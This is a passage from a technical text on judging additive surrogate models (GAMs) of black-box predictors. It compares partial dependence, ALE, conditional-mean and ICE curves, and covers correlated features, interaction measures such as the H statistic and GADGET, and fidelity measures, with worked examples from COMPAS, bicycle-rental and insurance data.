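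The audit therefore can't determine whether COMPAS uses race as an input. But it does find that, among people who look alike in the data, the scores differ by race more than the recorded outcomes do. That is worth knowing about a score in daily use, and a new three-rule model would not have revealed it.

### Equally accurate GAMs that contradict each other

Replacing a black box with a GAM also raises the question of which GAM. Chang and colleagues trained several kinds to predict reoffending from the data that ProPublica had collected, and compared three with nearly the same accuracy:

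| GAM | AUC | Effect of race |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy boosted trees | 74.5% | None |
| Smooth splines | 74.3% | Strong |
| Fused lasso (flat steps) | 74.2% | Present |

The differences in AUC were far smaller than the variation between repeated runs, which was about 1.5 points. The fused lasso showed no effect of time spent in custody, while the splines showed risk rising steeply with it.

The greedy model's curve for race is flat because at each step the model adds a tree for whichever feature reduces the error most, so a weak feature that overlaps with stronger ones may never be used. The ordinary EBM cycles through the features in turn, and it found an effect of race. On census data, the greedy version's error was also 5% higher than the EBM's overall, and 19% higher for the 271 people whose race was recorded as "other".

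No type of GAM was accurate in every case. In a data set on intensive-care patients, missing values of a blood-oxygen measure had been replaced with the average, 332. Staff tend not to measure it in healthier patients, so risk drops sharply at that value. The EBM and the fused lasso showed the drop, but the splines smoothed it away. However, when Chang and colleagues generated outcomes from a smooth blood-pressure curve, the tree-based GAMs still showed jumps in it.

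These GAMs are purely additive, so on the log-odds scale their shape functions are also their partial dependence curves. A black box's curve for race may match that of one GAM trained on the labels but not that of another equally accurate one. A match or mismatch with a single such GAM is therefore weak evidence about the black box.

Rudin's argument still holds, but more narrowly than its admirers sometimes claim. An interpretable model lets people see what it does, but they still have to find out whether what it does is right. For example, if a GAM's curve for race is flat, the GAM ignores race when it makes a prediction. The flat curve isn't evidence that risk is unrelated to race, or that other features don't carry the same information.

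### Simplified models as aids to understanding

Another reply is that surrogates can be useful even though they are wrong somewhere. In *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning*, the philosopher Andrés Páez (2024) compares simple surrogates, such as short rule lists, to the toy models of science, which are extremely simple and deliberately idealised. Scientists learn from these models even though they know the details are false. One important difference, Páez notes, is that a scientific toy model represents something in the world, while a surrogate represents another model.

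Engineers use the ideal gas law, which ignores the forces between molecules, because they know that it works at low pressure and fails at high pressure. A surrogate with matching PD curves reproduces the black box's average effects, but the curves don't show where the surrogate fails. To use the surrogate in the same way, a reader would also need to know its fidelity and the kinds of case in which it goes wrong.

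Rudin accepts that many so-called explanations usefully summarize a model's predictions, and proposes calling them "summaries of predictions" or "trends". This position is more moderate than the paper's title suggests.

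## Correlated features and the choice of curve

When features are correlated, a mismatch between partial dependence (PD) curves can be a poor guide to where a surrogate fails. A well-distilled GAM is guaranteed to match the black box's PD curves only if the features are independent, and real features seldom are. For example, hot days come in summer, and heavy cars have powerful engines. With such features, a surrogate that reproduces the black box almost perfectly can fail the PD comparison while a worse one passes.

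### Predictions where there are no data

When features are correlated, PD overwrites a feature's values in ways that create combinations missing from the training data, so the model extrapolates. Apley illustrates this with 200 rows in which two features lie close to the line x₂ = x₁, between 0 and 1. When PD sets x₁ to 0.3 in every row, about 70% of the altered rows lie farther from that line than 95% of the real rows do.

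The model has to predict something for these rows, but its training did not penalise bad predictions there. Apley fitted a regression tree with 100 leaves to the outcome x₁ + x₂². In the empty corner where x₁ is small and x₂ is large, the tree's predictions were much too high, which raised the PD curve for x₁ at small values of x₁. ALE moves each row only within its own narrow interval, and its curves stayed close to the true effects. The conditional-mean curves for the two features looked similar because each contained the effects of both.

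In a second experiment, Apley added noise to the outcome and trained a small neural network on each of 50 new data sets. The networks' cross-validated R squared was between 0.965 and 0.975, and the best possible value given the noise was about 0.972. The networks were therefore about as accurate as any model could be, so they must have agreed closely with one another on realistic rows. Their ALE curves were all close to the truth, but many of their PD curves were too inaccurate to be useful. If two of these networks had been a black box and its surrogate, a gap between their PD curves might have shown only that they extrapolated differently into the corners without data.

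In *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024) give the same warning about all methods that change inputs one at a time, citing earlier work by Hooker and colleagues. They add that equally spaced grids can make the extrapolation worse.

Grömping separates two criticisms of PD that critics often treat as one. The first is that some altered rows are impossible, such as a six-year-old who is 193 cm tall. The second, which Grömping considers more important, is that a model may predict badly even for a sensible combination of values if the training data did not include it. A linear model can extrapolate more safely than a forest if its form is right, because the form continues beyond the data. But when features are strongly correlated, two linear models may fit the data almost equally well and still make very different predictions in regions without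 data.

Once an additive surrogate's curves have been fitted to the real rows, its prediction for any other combination of feature values is the sum of those curves, whatever the black box predicts there.

### A product of two correlated features

Apley uses a small example to compare PD with ALE, and it works just as well for comparing a black box with a surrogate. Let the black box be

f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂

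where both features are standard normal and their correlation is 0.8. Both of its PD curves are flat, because each feature averages zero.

On real rows, however, the product is nearly additive. It can be written as

x₁x₂ = ½x₁² + ½x₂² − ½(x₁ − x₂)²

and the last term is usually small because the two features tend to be close together. To find the best additive approximation, try g = 0.8 + a(x₁² − 1) + a(x₂² − 1) and use the property that its average must equal the black box's among cases with any given value of x₁.

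1. Among cases with x₁ = v, x₂ averages 0.8v, so the black box averages 0.8v².
2. Among the same cases, x₂² − 1 averages 0.64(v² − 1), so g averages 0.8 + 1.64a(v² − 1).
3. The two averages agree at every v if 1.64a = 0.8, which gives a = 0.488.

The surrogate's R squared is 0.95. Its predictions are close to the black box's for realistic cases and wildly different for one that the data would practically never contain:

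| (x₁, x₂) | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| (1, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| (−1, −1) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| (2, −2) | −4.0 | 3.7 |

The combination (2, −2) is about 50 million times rarer than (2, 2), but PD gives them equal weight, because −2 and 2 are equally common values of x₂ taken alone. In the black box the two predictions cancel, and in the surrogate they do not. The choice of curve then determines whether the models appear to agree:

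| Curve for x₁ | Black box | Surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| PD | 0 | 0.488(x₁² − 1) |
| ALE | 0.400(x₁² − 1) | 0.488(x₁² − 1) |
| Conditional mean | 0.800(x₁² − 1) | 0.800(x₁² − 1) |

The black box's rate of change with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 0.8z among cases with x₁ = z. Adding up these averages gives an ALE curve of 0.4x₁² before centring. (Apley prints a coefficient twice as large, but the definition in the same paper gives 0.4, as does Grömping's general formula.) The conditional-mean curves of the black box and the surrogate coincide, as they must for any best additive approximation. Their ALE curves have the same shape but differ in height by about a fifth, because the surrogate minimises prediction error, which does not guarantee correct slopes.

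None of the disagreement in PD comes from noise or bad extrapolation by the black box, which is an exact formula. The flat curve describes the formula correctly. Varying the correlation shows how little the PD gap then has to do with fidelity:

| Correlation | R squared of the best additive surrogate | Gap between PD curves | Gap between ALE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 64% | 0.57 | 0.21 |
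| 0.8 | 95% | 0.69 | 0.12 |
| 0.95 | 99.7% | 0.71 | 0.03 |

The gap between the PD curves is zero in the first row, where the surrogate reproduces none of the black-box model's behavior, and largest where the surrogate reproduces nearly all of it. The ALE gap is a better guide at high correlations, but it is also zero in the first row.

Comparing PD curves can favor the worse of two surrogates, as it does for Grömping's linear model with an interaction. The true model is 200 + x₁ − 0.5x₂ + 0.1x₁x₂, where x₁ has mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and x₂ has mean 50 and standard deviation 5. At a correlation of 0.9, the additive linear model with the same PD curves as the true model has a mean squared distance of 1.81 from it. A flexible GAM distilled from the true model would reduce this distance to about 0.02 by bending its curves, which would then no longer match the straight PD lines.

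Here the GAM matches the true model's ALE curve for x₂ better than the linear model does. The true model's curve has a slope of 0.14 at x₂ = 40 and 0.86 at x₂ = 60. The GAM's slopes at those points are about 0.10 and 0.90, while the linear model's slope is 0.5 everywhere.

### How large the errors are for fitted models

Heiß and colleagues included a setting with strong correlation in their simulations. The outcome was x₁ + x₂²/2 + x₁x₂ plus noise, x₁ and x₂ had a correlation of 0.9, and two further features had no effect. They trained XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, and a GAM with pairwise terms, both carefully tuned, on 8,000 rows, and computed the curves on another 2,000. The errors below are typical distances (root mean squares) between a fitted model's curve and the same kind of curve for the true function:

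| Curve | XGBoost | GAM with pairwise terms |
|---|---|---|
| PD for x₁ | 0.42 | 0.04 |
| PD for x₂ | 0.35 | 0.04 |
| ALE for x₂ | 0.07 | 0.02 |

The true PD curve for x₁ is x₁ itself, with a standard deviation of 1, so an error of 0.42 is large. XGBoost's ALE error for x₁ was only 0.07. Nearly all of its squared PD error was systematic bias. Increasing the training rows from 1,000 to 8,000, and the averaging sample in proportion, cut the squared ALE error for x₁ by almost 90% but the squared PD error by only 40%. The extra rows lay near the same diagonal, so they added little information about the corners.

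The GAM had an advantage because the true function has exactly the form that a GAM with pairwise terms can represent. Even so, a deliberately overfitted GAM had a PD error of 0.47 for x₁, almost all of it due to variation between training samples, while its ALE error was only 0.04.

It is less certain how closely the two tuned models agreed on realistic rows. The paper's appendix states that both beat a linear regression on 10,000 test rows but gives no accuracy figures. The small ALE errors suggest that both models had roughly the right average slopes near the data. An analyst who used this GAM as a label-trained surrogate for XGBoost would probably have seen that the two models' PD curves differed greatly while their ALE curves matched closely.

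ALE was sometimes less accurate than PD. In a setting with independent features, tuned XGBoost's squared error for one interacting feature was 0.017 for ALE and 0.008 for PD.

Selbæk and Hammer measured something different: how well a black box's summed PD curves reproduce its predictions on real rows. Multiplying each curve by a fitted coefficient, which gained next to nothing with independent features, raised the R squared with correlated ones, by these percentages of its original value:

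| Correlation between every pair of features | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 1.4% | 0.9% | 2.4% | 2.0% |
| 0.60 | 4.8% | 4.1% | 18% | 7.2% |
| 0.85 | 7.1% | 3.9% | 59% | 38% |

At a correlation of 0.85, the unscaled curves still reproduced the tree ensembles well, with an R squared of about 0.9. They did much worse for the neural network (0.54) and the support vector machine (0.62), both smooth models. Selbæk and Hammer suggest, but have not tested, that this is because a tree ensemble's predictions in empty regions can't go beyond the values it learned from the data, whereas a smooth model's can drift far above or below them and distort the height of its PD curves.

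Boosted trees did badly in one study and well in the other, but the two studies use different standards. Suppose a tree ensemble has learned x₁x₂ from rows near the diagonal. At (2, −2) it will probably predict a value well above the correct −4, because the nearest training rows have large positive products. Its PD curve will then bend upwards instead of staying flat. The bent curve is a poor estimate of the true function's PD, but it is closer to the curve of the best additive surrogate, so it reconstructs the predictions on real rows better than the flat curve does. Such an ensemble might well match a distilled GAM on PD where the exact formula would not.

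Selbæk and Hammer consider unscaled curves adequate for practical purposes. They estimate that skipping the rescaling loses 1 to 2% of the R squared when correlations are typical of real tabular data. The gap was larger in their own results on 13 real data sets, where the average R squared was 0.70 with unscaled PD curves and 0.81 after rescaling. Noise and other faults in the curves may have contributed to that difference.

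Switching to ALE didn't solve the problem on those data sets. Summed ALE curves had an average R squared of 0.71, which was not distinguishable from PD's 0.70. Selbæk and Hammer tentatively suggest that ALE does better because it avoids extrapolation but worse where features interact, and that both effects occur in real data.

### Effects that move from one feature to another

When features are correlated, two models can also represent the same effect through different features. Tan and colleagues tested this on a dataset of hourly bicycle rentals with about 17,000 rows. It includes both temperature and "feeling temperature", which have a correlation of 0.988. They doubled the number of rentals in every row with a temperature between 15 and 18, left the feeling temperature unchanged, and retrained a neural network and its additive explanation.

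A bump appeared in the curves for both temperature and feeling temperature, though ideally it would have appeared only in the temperature curve. They made a similar change for humidity values between 55 and 65. Humidity's strongest correlation with any other feature is 0.346, and the only spillover they report is between the two temperatures.

The experiment doesn't show whether the network or the surrogate divided the effect. Nearly all the altered rows also have a feeling temperature within a narrow range, so the network could use either feature, or some of each, and lose little accuracy. PD curves for the network could help settle the question, but computing them requires its predictions for hours that are 16 degrees and feel like 35.

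As an extreme example of how this can affect a comparison, suppose that the black box's prediction is x₁ and the surrogate's is x₂, where both features are standardised and their correlation is 0.988. The surrogate's R squared is 97.6%, because the mean squared difference between the features is only 0.024.

| Slope of the curve | Black box, x₁ | Surrogate, x₁ | Black box, x₂ | Surrogate, x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
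| PD | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| ALE | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Conditional mean | 1 | 0.988 | 0.988 | 1 |

PD and ALE both show that the models use different features, but the conditional-mean curves barely show it. A perfectly fitted distilled GAM would use the right feature, since it could reproduce x₁ exactly. With limited data and heavy smoothing, however, a surrogate may well use the wrong feature, because doing so worsens its fit so little. The risk is greater for a surrogate trained on the labels.

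Confusing the two features hardly matters when forecasting rentals on ordinary days, but it would matter a great deal if they were a person's race and neighbourhood and a court wanted to know which one a risk score used.

### True to the model or true to the data

People who work on explaining predictions often describe this as a choice between being true to the model and being true to the data. Being true to the model means giving a feature credit only if changing it changes the output, even if testing this requires unrealistic rows. Being true to the data means describing the model only on cases that occur, even if a feature the model ignores then gets credit through a correlated feature that the model uses.

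PD follows the first view, and the conditional-mean curve follows the second. ALE is a compromise between them. Its curve is flat for an input that the model ignores, but it measures changes only close to real rows.

Apley argues for ALE using the product of two features as an example. Raising x₁ slightly changes the product at a rate of x₂, and when the features are positively correlated, x₂ tends to have the same sign as x₁. A U-shaped curve conveys this, unlike a flat one. Yet Apley calls the debate largely academic in this example, because nobody should interpret single-feature curves on their own when the interaction is so strong.

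The case for PD is that its curve doesn't change when only the correlation between features changes. The ALE curve for Grömping's linear model bends downwards at a correlation of −0.9 and upwards at +0.9, although the formula is the same. Someone who read the ALE curve as a description of the formula would conclude that the two models were different. Xin and colleagues cite Grömping as arguing that PD is conceptually sounder than either alternative.

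For comparing a black box with a surrogate, there is no need to declare a winner, because agreement on each curve supports a different claim:

| Curves that match | What the match supports | What else can cause a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| PD | Overwriting one input changes both models' average predictions in the same way | Differences on rows that never occur |
| ALE | Small changes to real cases have the same average effect in both models | Too few rows in each interval |
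| Conditional mean | Both models make the same average prediction among cases with each value | Too little data at that value |

A match on the conditional-mean curves is the weakest evidence about how the models work. In the earlier example, the surrogate predicts rearrest from a person's district, while the black box uses only prior arrests. If half the people have a prior arrest, the black box's average prediction is 90% in district A and 10% elsewhere, compared with 100% and 0% for the surrogate. These curves look alike, although the PD curves showed that only the surrogate uses the district.

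PD is therefore the natural choice for an auditor who wants to know whether a model uses an input at all. ALE suits an insurer who wants to know how predicted claims would change if each of its current customers drove slightly more. If the PD curves differ while the ALE curves agree and fidelity on held-out data is high, the models probably differ mainly on combinations of inputs that are missing from the data. That may be harmless, but not if such combinations could occur later. For example, a bicycle scheme that moves to a city with warm winters will need predictions for hot January days, for which the surrogate and the black box may give quite different results.

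ALE also needs an order for the categories of a feature, as Grömping notes, which is a practical limit for features such as make of car that have no natural order. But it needs only two predictions per row, while a PD curve with 50 grid values needs 50.

Scale also matters more for ALE than for PD. In a claims model that multiplies the features' effects, PD on the original scale recovers the shape of each factor even when the features are correlated, but ALE is guaranteed to do so only if they are independent. Analysts should therefore compare ALE curves for such models on the log scale.

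A modeller can also alter PD curves deliberately while keeping nearly all of the model's predictions unchanged, as Xin and colleagues show.

### When a curve has a causal reading

A PD curve shows how changing the real feature would affect the outcome, and not just the prediction, only if the other features in the model also satisfy the back-door criterion. Xin and colleagues report this further condition from Zhao and Hastie (2021). The other features must account for every source of association between the feature and the outcome except the feature's own effect, which usually requires including common causes of the two. None of them may be a consequence of the feature.

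If the condition holds, the average outcome after setting the feature to v equals the average outcome at v for each combination of the other features, averaged over the whole population. PD performs the same calculation with the model's predictions in place of the true averages. The causal reading therefore also requires the model to be accurate at the combinations PD creates, so extrapolation can make that reading wrong even when the table contains every common cause.

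In the bicycle data, the season affects both the temperature and the number of rentals, so it belongs in the model. Including the feeling temperature is a problem because it partly depends on the temperature. PD changes the temperature but keeps the feeling temperature fixed, so it leaves out the effect warm weather has on rentals by making the day feel warmer. The curve therefore can't show the total effect of temperature on rentals, however accurate the model is.

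Loftus and colleagues (2023) proposed a version of the partial dependence plot that starts from an explicit causal model. Xin and colleagues point out that such a model can be hard to establish in practice.

Agreement between two models is not evidence that the back-door condition holds. Suppose that school holidays raise rentals, tend to fall on warm days, and are missing from the table. The PD curves for temperature from a black box and a GAM trained on the same records will both include some of the holidays' effect, and they may match closely because they share this error.

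In the simplest version, the outcome equals a hidden variable U, and the recorded feature x has a correlation of 0.8 with U but no effect on the outcome. Both U and x are standard normal. The best prediction from x is 0.8x, so any two accurate models will have PD curves with a slope of 0.8, although changing x would not change the outcome. More data would bring both slopes closer to 0.8. A GAM distilled from the black box would reproduce the slope without being trained on any outcomes. To discover that the causal slope is zero, the analyst would need different data, such as data from an experiment that sets x at random.

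## Effects that differ between cases and cancel in the average

Important features can have flat partial dependence curves, as earlier examples showed, because opposite effects on different cases cancel in the average. Goldstein and colleagues simulated such a case with the outcome

Y = 0.2x₁ − 5x₂ + 10x₂·[x₃ ≥ 0] + noise

where the bracket equals 1 if x₃ is at least zero and 0 otherwise, and the three features are independent and uniform between −1 and 1. One more unit of x₂ lowers the outcome by 5 when x₃ is negative and raises it by 5 when it is not. They fitted boosted trees to 1,000 rows. The PD curve for x₂ was nearly flat, although a scatter plot of the raw data shows at once that x₂ matters. The ICE curves, which show the prediction for one row at a time, formed two bundles, one rising and one falling.

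A GAM distilled from these trees would match the flat curve and give x₂ almost no effect in any case.

### The individual curves of both models

The black box x₁ + 3x₁x₂, whose best additive surrogate is x₁, has the same problem in a less obvious form. To draw a row's ICE curve for x₁, hold x₂ at that row's value. The result is a straight line with slope 1 + 3x₂:

| Value of x₂ | Black box, slope of the ICE curve | Surrogate, slope of the ICE curve | Share of cases with a lower black-box slope |
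|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | −5 | 1 | 2% |
| −1 | −2 | 1 | 16% |
| −1/3 | 0 | 1 | 37% |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 98% |

The slopes average 1, which is the slope of both models' PD curves. But for the 37% of cases with x₂ below −1/3, raising x₁ lowers the black box's prediction and raises the surrogate's. Only about a quarter of cases have a slope between 0 and 2.

The surrogate is a GAM, so its ICE curves for a given feature are parallel on the additive scale and coincide once each is centred. The black box may have a different centred curve for every row. The spread of those curves around their average is the part of the feature's effect that the surrogate cannot represent, however well the analyst fits it.

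### What the spread measures

When the features are independent, the functional ANOVA gives this spread an exact meaning. It splits the black box into a constant, the centred PD curve dⱼ of feature j, the sum Iⱼ of all interactions that involve feature j, and terms without feature j.

1. Take one row's ICE curve and subtract the curve's own mean over the distribution of feature j. The constant and the terms without feature j are the same all along the curve, so they drop out. What remains is dⱼ(v) + Iⱼ(v, rᵢ), where rᵢ stands for the row's other features.
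2. Average over the rows. The interactions average zero at every v, which leaves dⱼ(v), the centred PD curve.
3. Subtract this average from each row's curve. The difference is Iⱼ(v, rᵢ).
4. Square the difference, and average over all rows and all values of v:

spreadⱼ = E[Iⱼ²]

The average squared spread is therefore the variance of all the interactions involving the feature. In the example, the difference is 3x₁x₂. Its mean square is 9, out of a total variance of 10 in the black box's predictions.

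The spread for x₂ is also 9, because the same product involves both features. Adding up the spreads of all features counts a two-feature interaction twice and a three-feature interaction three times. So the error that no additive surrogate can remove, written E[r²] earlier, is at least the largest single spread and at most half the sum of all the spreads. In the example, both limits are 9. An analyst can compute these limits from the black box alone, before training a surrogate.

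The calculation requires subtracting each curve's mean. For display, Goldstein and colleagues instead centre the curves by setting them all to zero at one end of the feature's range. This makes diverging curves easy to see but inflates the spread. Setting the example's curves to zero at x₁ = −2 would give an average squared spread of 45.

### Reading centred and derivative curves

Goldstein and colleagues modelled the depression scores of 156 patients in a clinical trial who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The PD curve for treatment was flat, but the pinned curves showed that switching a patient's treatment changed the predicted score by up to about 3 points in either direction, a span of almost 20% of the range of observed scores. The model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.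 A GAM with the same flat curve would imply that the choice of treatment makes no difference to any patient.

A derivative ICE plot shows the estimated slope of each ICE curve at each grid value, with the standard deviation of the slopes underneath. If the feature has no interactions, all the slope curves coincide. If it has interactions, the standard deviation shows where in the feature's range they occur. In a random forest model of Boston house prices, the slopes for the average age of homes were all near zero below about 60 years, but above that some were positive and others negative. Colouring the pinned curves by house size suggested that the direction depended on size, since predicted prices tended to rise with age in districts with larger homes and fall in the others.

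*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) warns that differences between ICE curves can also come from noise or overfitting. Goldstein and colleagues test for this with a line-up. They fit a model in which the feature's effect is purely additive, create 19 artificial data sets by adding reshuffled residuals to its predictions, and refit the black box to each. A viewer then tries to pick the real ICE plot out of the 20. If there is no real interaction, the viewer has a one in 20 chance of picking it. The real plot was easy to spot for the depression trial, but much harder for the effect of acidity on ratings of white wine.

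Whether an interaction is real matters less to someone judging a surrogate than to a doctor choosing a treatment, because even an interaction learned from noise changes the black box's predictions, and an additive surrogate leaves it out.

### Which features interact

A wide spread shows that a feature interacts with something, but not with what. Colouring the curves by a second feature helps if there are only a few candidates. Otherwise, the analyst can compute a two-feature PD surface, overwriting both features at once. To isolate the interaction, subtract each row's mean and each column's mean from the table and add back the overall mean. Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, give a small table that shows how this works:

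| | PD at x₂ = 0 | PD at x₂ = 1 | Effect of x₂ | What remains at x₂ = 0 | What remains at x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 1 | 100 | 120 | 20 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 2 | 90 | 110 | 20 | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| x₁ = 3 | 70 | 130 | 60 | −13.3 | 13.3 |

For a GAM, every entry in the last two columns would be zero.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, turn the idea into a score, the H statistic. With all PD functions centred, and the sums running over the rows of the data,

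H²ⱼₖ = Σ [PDⱼₖ − PDⱼ − PDₖ]² / Σ PDⱼₖ²

This is the share of the surface's variation that the two single-feature curves miss. A second version resembles Friedman's earlier check of one feature against all the others together:

H²ⱼ = Σ [f − PDⱼ − PD₋ⱼ]² / Σ f²

Here PD₋ⱼ is the joint PD function of all features except j. If the features are independent, the numerator divided by the number of rows estimates the average squared ICE spread, so H²ⱼ is that spread as a share of the black box's variance. In the running example, both versions equal 0.9.

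A model trained on noisy data will have some interactions even if the true function has none, so Friedman and Popescu compare H with its values in models refitted to artificial data without interactions. In a simulated data set with 100 features, only eight of which had any effect, this comparison correctly identified one group of three interacting features and one interacting pair.

Later users found problems with H. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* (2024) notes that H has no agreed threshold for a strong interaction, can exceed 1, and can be unstable when estimated from a subsample of rows. *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (2018) found that, in a boosted model of a standard simulated data set, H missed the one true interaction and was highest for pairs of irrelevant features.

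Gao and Sun trace this kind of failure to the denominator. Two irrelevant features have an almost flat PD surface, so a tiny irregularity can be a large share of its variation. On the same boosted models, ranking pairs by the numerator alone raised the share of true pairs found in the top 15 from 48% to 88%. For anyone interested only in influential interactions, Friedman and Popescu had already suggested dividing by the variation of the whole model's predictions, which is the same for every pair. This version also suits the comparison with a surrogate better, because the comparison is meant to show how much of the black box the GAM leaves out.

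Pairwise scores can miss interactions among three features. If the black box is x₁x₂x₃ and the features are independent with mean zero, every two-feature partial dependence surface is flat. But the ICE curves for x₁ have slope x₂x₃, which differs from row to row. Wide ICE spreads with low scores for every pair therefore suggest interactions among three or more features.

### Regions where the curves agree

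Herbinger, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions*, look for groups of cases whose ICE curves have similar shapes. Their method, GADGET, grows a decision tree:

1. Centre the ICE curves of every feature of interest by their means.
2. For each possible split of the data, such as age above or below 30, compute the average centred curve in each of the two groups.
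3. Add up the squared distances between the individual curves and their group's average, over all the features of interest.
4. Keep the split with the smallest total, and repeat within each group until further splits bring little improvement.

They prove that this total depends only on interactions involving the chosen features. If the analyst lets GADGET split on every feature involved in those interactions, enough splits will reduce the total to zero. Each group then has a single centred curve per feature, which an additive model can represent exactly.

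GADGET was applied to a support vector machine trained to predict the COMPAS risk category of 3,373 defendants from age, number of prior crimes, severity of the charge, ethnicity and gender. It split the defendants at age 32.5, then split both groups at 4.5 prior crimes. Dividing the defendants into these four groups reduced the total spread by 86%. Among younger defendants, predicted risk fell very quickly with age for those with few priors but only slowly for those with more than four.

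The PD plot for ethnicity showed a slightly higher average risk for African-American defendants than for white defendants. In the regional plots, the difference was larger for older defendants with many priors and younger defendants with few, and small in the other two groups. A GAM would show one difference in log-odds for everyone, and an auditor who checked it against the overall PD curve would miss the groups in which ethnicity mattered most. The support vector machine is a model of the COMPAS scores, so these results do not show how COMPAS itself works.

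### Measuring importance before averaging

Analysts sometimes use the standard deviation of a PD curve as a measure of the feature's importance, which gives a misleadingly low value when effects cancel. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2025), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations*, reverse the order of the steps. They compute the standard deviation of each ICE curve and then average those. They tried both measures on Goldstein's function, without the noise:

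| | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation of the PD curve | 0.116 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| Average standard deviation of the ICE curves | 0.116 | 2.908 | 2.505 |
| Variation in that figure between ICE curves | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.449 |

The PD measure ranks x₁ first, although x₁ matters least. The two measures agree for x₁ because it has no interactions. They would agree for every feature of a GAM, so a large difference between them for a feature of the black box is a sign that an additive surrogate will understate that feature's importance.

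The last row of the table is a less reliable sign of interactions. It is zero for x₂, even though the effect of x₂ changes sign, because slopes of −5 and +5 give curves with the same standard deviation. Palar and colleagues therefore also correlate each ICE curve with the PD curve. A wide range of correlations shows that the PD curve misrepresents the direction or shape of many individual effects, but the correlation is meaningless when the PD curve is flat.

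They then studied the drag on 510 wing profiles at 13 angles to the airflow, using a polynomial model that reproduced held-out simulations with an R squared of 0.994. Both measures ranked the same four features highest, so the new measure gave different results mainly for less important features. One of these describes the shape of the lower surface. Increasing this feature raised drag at positive angles and lowered drag at smaller ones, so its PD curve was close to flat.

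### Where individual curves mislead

ICE curves use the same altered rows as PD, so they extrapolate too. Goldstein and colleagues simulated data in which no row had both features positive, and a random forest's ICE curves still rose steadily through the empty region. They suggest marking each curve at the row's real value so readers can see which parts of the curve lie far from any data.

When features are correlated, the spread of the ICE curves no longer measures the error an additive surrogate must make. For the earlier black box x₁x₂ with a correlation of 0.8, the ICE curves for x₁ have slope x₂, and their average squared spread is 1. The best additive surrogate has a mean squared error of only about 0.08 on real rows, because most of the spread comes from combinations of feature values that hardly ever occur.

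Extrapolation can also lead GADGET to the wrong regions. Herbinger and colleagues tested it on neural networks trained on data in which the effect of x₁ changed sign with x₃. When the two features had a correlation of 0.9, the version based on ICE curves split first on the wrong feature in 30% of runs, while a version based on the local slopes used in ALE never did.

Plots with hundreds of ICE curves are hard to read, which *Beyond Additive Decompositions* (2026) calls the "spaghetti plot" problem. Regional plots are easier to read, but their number grows quickly. Herbinger and colleagues studied a random forest that classified emails as spam from 57 features. They narrowed the analysis to 12 interacting features and found five regions, which produced 60 regional curves and still left a third of the spread.

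### When a richer surrogate makes agreement more informative

The easiest improvement is to keep the additive surrogate and compare the models on parts of the data. In the running example, we can split the rows at x₂ = 0 and compute each model's PD curve for x₁ in each half. The black box's slope is about 3.4 where x₂ is positive and −1.4 where it is negative, while the surrogate's slope is 1 in both. The fitting procedure guarantees a match over all rows but not within each half, so agreement in both halves would be evidence that x₁ and x₂ do not interact strongly.

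If the halves disagree, the analyst can give the surrogate a separate curve for each. If the features are independent, fitting the surrogate well will then make the regional curves match too, whatever interactions remain. This match is as expected as the earlier one, but it allows less error. In the example, the average squared spread within the regions falls from 9 to 3.3 with two halves and to 1.3 with four equal groups.

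A single product term would remove the spread altogether, so pairwise terms suit interactions that change gradually, while splitting the data into regions suits abrupt ones. In hourly bicycle data, demand peaks with the morning and evening commutes on working days and around midday on other days. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) fits a model with one curve for the hour on working days and another for days off, which closes 83% of the accuracy gap between a GAM and a model with pairwise terms. A reader would have to combine a curve with seven surfaces to see the effect of the hour in the pairwise model. In a user study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from the regional curves than from heat maps of pairwise terms.

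If the surrogate has pairwise terms, the analyst should compare the two-feature PD surfaces as well as the single curves. Comparing the two models' centred ICE curves row by row is a stricter test. If the features are independent and these curves match for every row and feature, the models' predictions can differ only by a constant.

Which pairs to add depends on the surrogate's purpose. Gao and Sun train two models on separate parts of the data and keep a pair only if the second model reproduces a substantial part of the interaction found in the first. In French motor insurance data, the second model reproduced 78% of the interaction between vehicle age and brand, but only 3% of the interaction between vehicle age and region, although the latter was the fifth strongest in the first model. An insurer building a tariff to replace the black box should leave out the interaction with region,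 which is probably noise, but an auditor explaining the first model should include it because it affects that model's prices.

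## How much of a fitted model an additive surrogate reproduces

An analyst can check whether a surrogate reproduces a black box by comparing the two models' predictions on held-out cases. This takes one prediction per model for each case, far fewer than a PD curve needs, and it detects every interaction that the surrogate leaves out. Comparing PD curves is not enough, since an earlier surrogate matched both of its black box's curves but reproduced only a tenth of the variation.

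### Measures of fidelity

The usual measure is R squared, with the black box's predictions in place of the outcomes:

R² = 1 − Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²

Here f̄ is the black box's average prediction. The result is 1 if the two models agree on every case, 0 if the surrogate does only as well as predicting f̄ for every case, and negative if it does worse. Herbinger, Dandl and colleagues (2023) compute it on both training and test data in *Leveraging Model-based Trees as Interpretable Surrogate Models for Model Distillation*. The test figure matters more, because a flexible surrogate can memorise its training rows.

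R squared makes errors look smaller than they are. Suppose a bicycle model's predictions have a standard deviation of 1,500 rentals a day. A surrogate with an R squared of 0.95 reproduces them with a root mean square error of about 335 rentals a day, and one with 0.70 has an error of about 820.

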